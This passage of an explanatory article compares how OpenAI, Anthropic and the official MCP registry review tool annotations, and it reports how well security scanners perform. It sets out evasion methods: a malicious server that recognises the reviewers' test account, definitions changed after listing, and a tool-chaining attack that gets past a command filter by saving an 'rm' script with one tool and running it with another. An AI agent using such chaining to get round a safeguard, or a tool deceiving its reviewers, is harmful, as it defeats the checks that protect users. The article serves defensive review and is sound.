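OpenAI says mismatched annotations are a common reason it rejects apps. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer rejected for this reason asked whether reviewers also expected `idempotentHint`. In *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup*, a developer who had been rejected twice complained that the rejection emails didn't identify the faulty tool. The submission portal now lists findings by tool.

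### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic requires tools to have descriptions that precisely match what they do and all applicable annotations, "in particular" a title, `readOnlyHint` and `destructiveHint`. In practice, it checks for a title and either `readOnlyHint: true` on tools that only read or `destructiveHint: true` on tools that modify or delete data. Anthropic's listed submission steps don't include a justification for the annotations. Missing annotations accounted for 30% of rejections, according to Anthropic's *What is MCP?*, which gives no figure for false annotations.

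Anthropic has a good reason to check these hints, because Claude can run a connector's tools that are marked read-only without asking the user each time, but always asks before running one marked destructive. Anthropic also rejects tools that combine reading and writing behind a general-purpose request argument, so it would probably make the travel company split `manage_booking` into separate tools.

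Anthropic automatically scans each server submitted to its directory and by default lists it with a "Community" label. It selects some servers, based on their usefulness to Claude users, for a slower review in which people test every tool, and labels those that pass "Verified". People may therefore never test an obscure server with dangerous tools. Anthropic warns that even a Verified label isn't a security audit. Users can also skip the directory and add any server by its address.

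| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Required annotations | Three hints, each true or false | A title, and a read-only or destructive hint |
| Written justification | No longer required | Not among the submission steps |
| Check before listing | Automated scans and a review with test cases | An automated scan, plus human tests for some servers |
| Changed tool definitions | Held until they pass automated checks | Live as soon as the provider deploys them |
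| Possible sanctions | Rejection, restriction or removal | Refusal or removal |

Both companies reject some risky tools even if they are accurately annotated. OpenAI allows plugins to sell only physical goods and normally requires customers to pay on the seller's own website. Anthropic excludes software that carries out financial transactions for users, unless Anthropic has agreed otherwise in writing. The travel company could offer `search_flights` in either directory, but not a `book_flight` tool that charges a saved card.

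### The official registry

The official MCP registry doesn't store tool definitions, so it has no annotations to review. Afsar describes the metadata it does hold as self-declared. A listing doesn't guarantee that a server starts, and many of the packages in Afsar's random sample failed to start.

The registry is also growing too fast for careful human review. It had 16,548 servers on 14 July 2026 and 24,135 on 22 August, an increase of about 195 a day. Shi and colleagues want registries to check each new server's descriptions against its code. The official registry would first have to collect the descriptions, and many remote providers don't publish their code.

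### What review adds and what it misses

Identity checks make it harder for a removed provider to return under a new name. They also help a host decide whose reassurances to accept, though they don't establish that a provider is honest. Testing tools before listing them can catch careless mistakes, such as a read-only label on a tool that sends email.

The main penalty for a false declaration is removal. OpenAI warns that misrepresentation or hidden behaviour may lead to removal from its program, though providers can appeal. Removal could be a serious loss for a company that gets many customers through ChatGPT, but it comes too late to stop a malicious provider that has already stolen what it wanted.

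Under Anthropic's directory terms, developers also make two contractual promises to Anthropic, though not to the traveller. They warrant that their software complies with Anthropic's policy, including the rule about accurate descriptions, and they agree to cover claims against Anthropic that arise from their software.

A dishonest provider can pass the tests that reviewers run before listing a tool. The provider supplies the test account, so its server can recognise calls from reviewers. A malicious `search_flights` could work correctly for that account while copying other users' details to a third party.

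Changes after listing are a larger problem. OpenAI scans published servers daily and keeps the old definition of a changed tool in use until the new one passes. If the travel company added `readOnlyHint: true` to `book_flight`, ChatGPT wouldn't receive the hint until the new definition passed. The model may also keep reading an outdated description while OpenAI holds an honest update. Like a stored hash, the daily comparison covers only the definition, so it can't detect a change in the code on the provider's server.

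Anthropic gives providers more freedom. It says they can add, change or remove tools by updating their server, without resubmitting it. A reviewer must approve changes to the tool names on the public listing, but not to the tools themselves. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* said there was "no scheduled re-review". The current version omits that phrase, and Anthropic's policy mentions ongoing reviews but gives no schedule.

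### Can scanners replace reviewers?

Like the host, a scanner that reads only the tool list cannot always tell a false definition from a true one. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's mcp-scanner on 1,907 agent sessions, using a mode that searches tool lists for suspicious text patterns. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the tampered cases and 16.3% of the others, so its warnings were no better than chance. It missed reworded instructions, as well as attacks that changed the code but not the list.

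The same researchers tried a tool that monitors the requests programs make to the operating system. It flagged every session, tampered or not, because its default rules treated Claude's ordinary activity as suspicious. The researchers were comparing both products with their own detectors. Better settings might have helped the second product, but no setting would let the first detect a change that isn't in the tool list.

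A larger study also found that false alarms are common. For *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) built MCPZoo, a collection of 64,611 distinct servers. They used AI agents to diagnose and repair faulty installations, and got more than 37,000 servers running well enough to test. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, but fewer than half of the alerts that the researchers checked by hand were correct. Results also differed between scanners.

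A warning that applies to almost every server is of little use to a directory. Suppose that 1% of servers are malicious and the scanners flag all of them. A warning would then raise the probability of malice only slightly:

```
0.01 / 0.9689 ≈ 1.03%
```

A clean result would be more informative, but a directory that required one would have to reject about 97% of servers.

More careful analysis of source code can do much better. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, describe SCAN-MCP, which looks for security flaws in single tools and in sequences of tools. It works in three stages:

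1. It finds the code behind each tool, using a language model to propose matches and a program to check them against the source.
2. It identifies where untrusted input enters and where it could do damage. For every pair of tools on a server, a model judges whether one could feed the other, and a program searches the resulting network for dangerous paths of up to four tools.
3. It writes a sketch of an attack with an effect that a person can look for, such as a new file or an outgoing request.

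In one example, `execute_command` refuses any command containing `rm`, which deletes files on many systems. An attacker can use `write_file` to save a script containing `rm`, then call `execute_command` to run it. Because `execute_command` checks only the command it receives, not the script's contents, the deletion goes ahead. A reviewer who examines each tool separately could easily miss this attack.

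SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports on 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. To measure its accuracy, Zha and colleagues drew 100 servers at random, in proportion to source and programming language, and tried to reproduce every reported attack in an isolated environment. They ran four other scanners on the same servers:

| Scanner | Reports | Confirmed by people | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, which follows fixed rules | 141 | 27 | 19% |
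| AI-Infra-Guard, which uses a language model | 191 | 70 | 37% |
| mcp-scanner, comparing code with descriptions | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A language model reading the whole repository | 126 | 64 | 51% |
| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 83% |

The researchers confirmed 19 of the 20 reports about sequences. The attack never worked when they called only the final tool in each confirmed sequence, which supports the decision to examine tools together.

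The 83% may not apply to all 27,123 reports, because the sample may not be typical. SCAN-MCP averaged 1.5 reports per server in the sample and 2.7 in the full collection. SCAN-MCP also misses real flaws. With its evidence filters off, people confirmed 168 of its 519 reports, which was 44 more than with the filters on. A directory could keep the filters on to avoid wasting reviewers' time, but it shouldn't treat a server with no reports as safe.

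SCAN-MCP also assumes that the server isn't malicious and runs its published code, then looks for ways to misuse it. This doesn't establish whether a tool's annotations are accurate, which a directory has to check, because they can be accurate or false whether or not the tool is vulnerable.

The mcp-scanner result is more relevant because the scanner compares descriptions with code in this mode. It reported only two problems among the 754 tools on the 100 servers, and both were false positives. DCIChecker flagged about a tenth of the tools in its own collection and was usually right. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Zha and colleagues confirmed a report only if they could reproduce its security effect. Even so, a directory's claim that it "scans" submissions is of little use without the scanner's error rates.

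Scanners work better for choosing which cases people should examine. OpenAI lets providers appeal, so a false alarm delays an honest provider's tool without permanently blocking it. Nobody appeals when a scanner misses a problem, so directories would still need to test some servers that pass, especially those with access to private data.

### Lessons from privacy labels in app stores

Mobile app stores have already tried relying on developers' declarations. Apple introduced privacy labels in its App Store in December 2020, and Google added a similar "Data safety" section to its Play store in 2022. In both, developers declare what data their apps collect and why.

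Many of the labels were wrong. Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (2022), in *Goodbye Tracking?*, studied 1,759 iPhone apps, of which about 22% claimed to collect no data. Of the apps making that claim, roughly four-fifths contained a tracking library, and over two-thirds contacted a known tracking company's domain when first opened. An app can contain a library without using it, so the second figure is better evidence of a false label.

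In *See No Evil*, Mozilla (2023) compared the labels of 40 popular Android apps with the apps' own privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80%. The sample was small, and Mozilla didn't test what the apps did. But when an app's label contradicts its privacy policy, at least one of them is inaccurate.

Apple and Google could both remove apps, but that power evidently didn't make the apps' privacy labels reliable. Mozilla also criticised Google's narrow definition of "sharing", which let developers leave out data they passed to service providers. MCP's narrow definition of "destructive" leaves a similar gap.

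A false tool annotation can do harm more directly than a false privacy label, because a host may skip a confirmation dialog based on the annotation, whereas a label affects only people who read it. False annotations can also be harder to investigate. A researcher can download an app and examine the code that users run, but a remote MCP server may run different code for every caller.

Annotations are easier to check in one respect, though. A reviewer can compare a test account before and after a call, whereas an outsider usually can't see what a company does with personal data after collecting it. If `search_flights` is labeled read-only and a new booking appears after the call, the label is false. OpenAI already asks for test accounts with sample data, so its reviewers could run this comparison on every tool labeled read-only.
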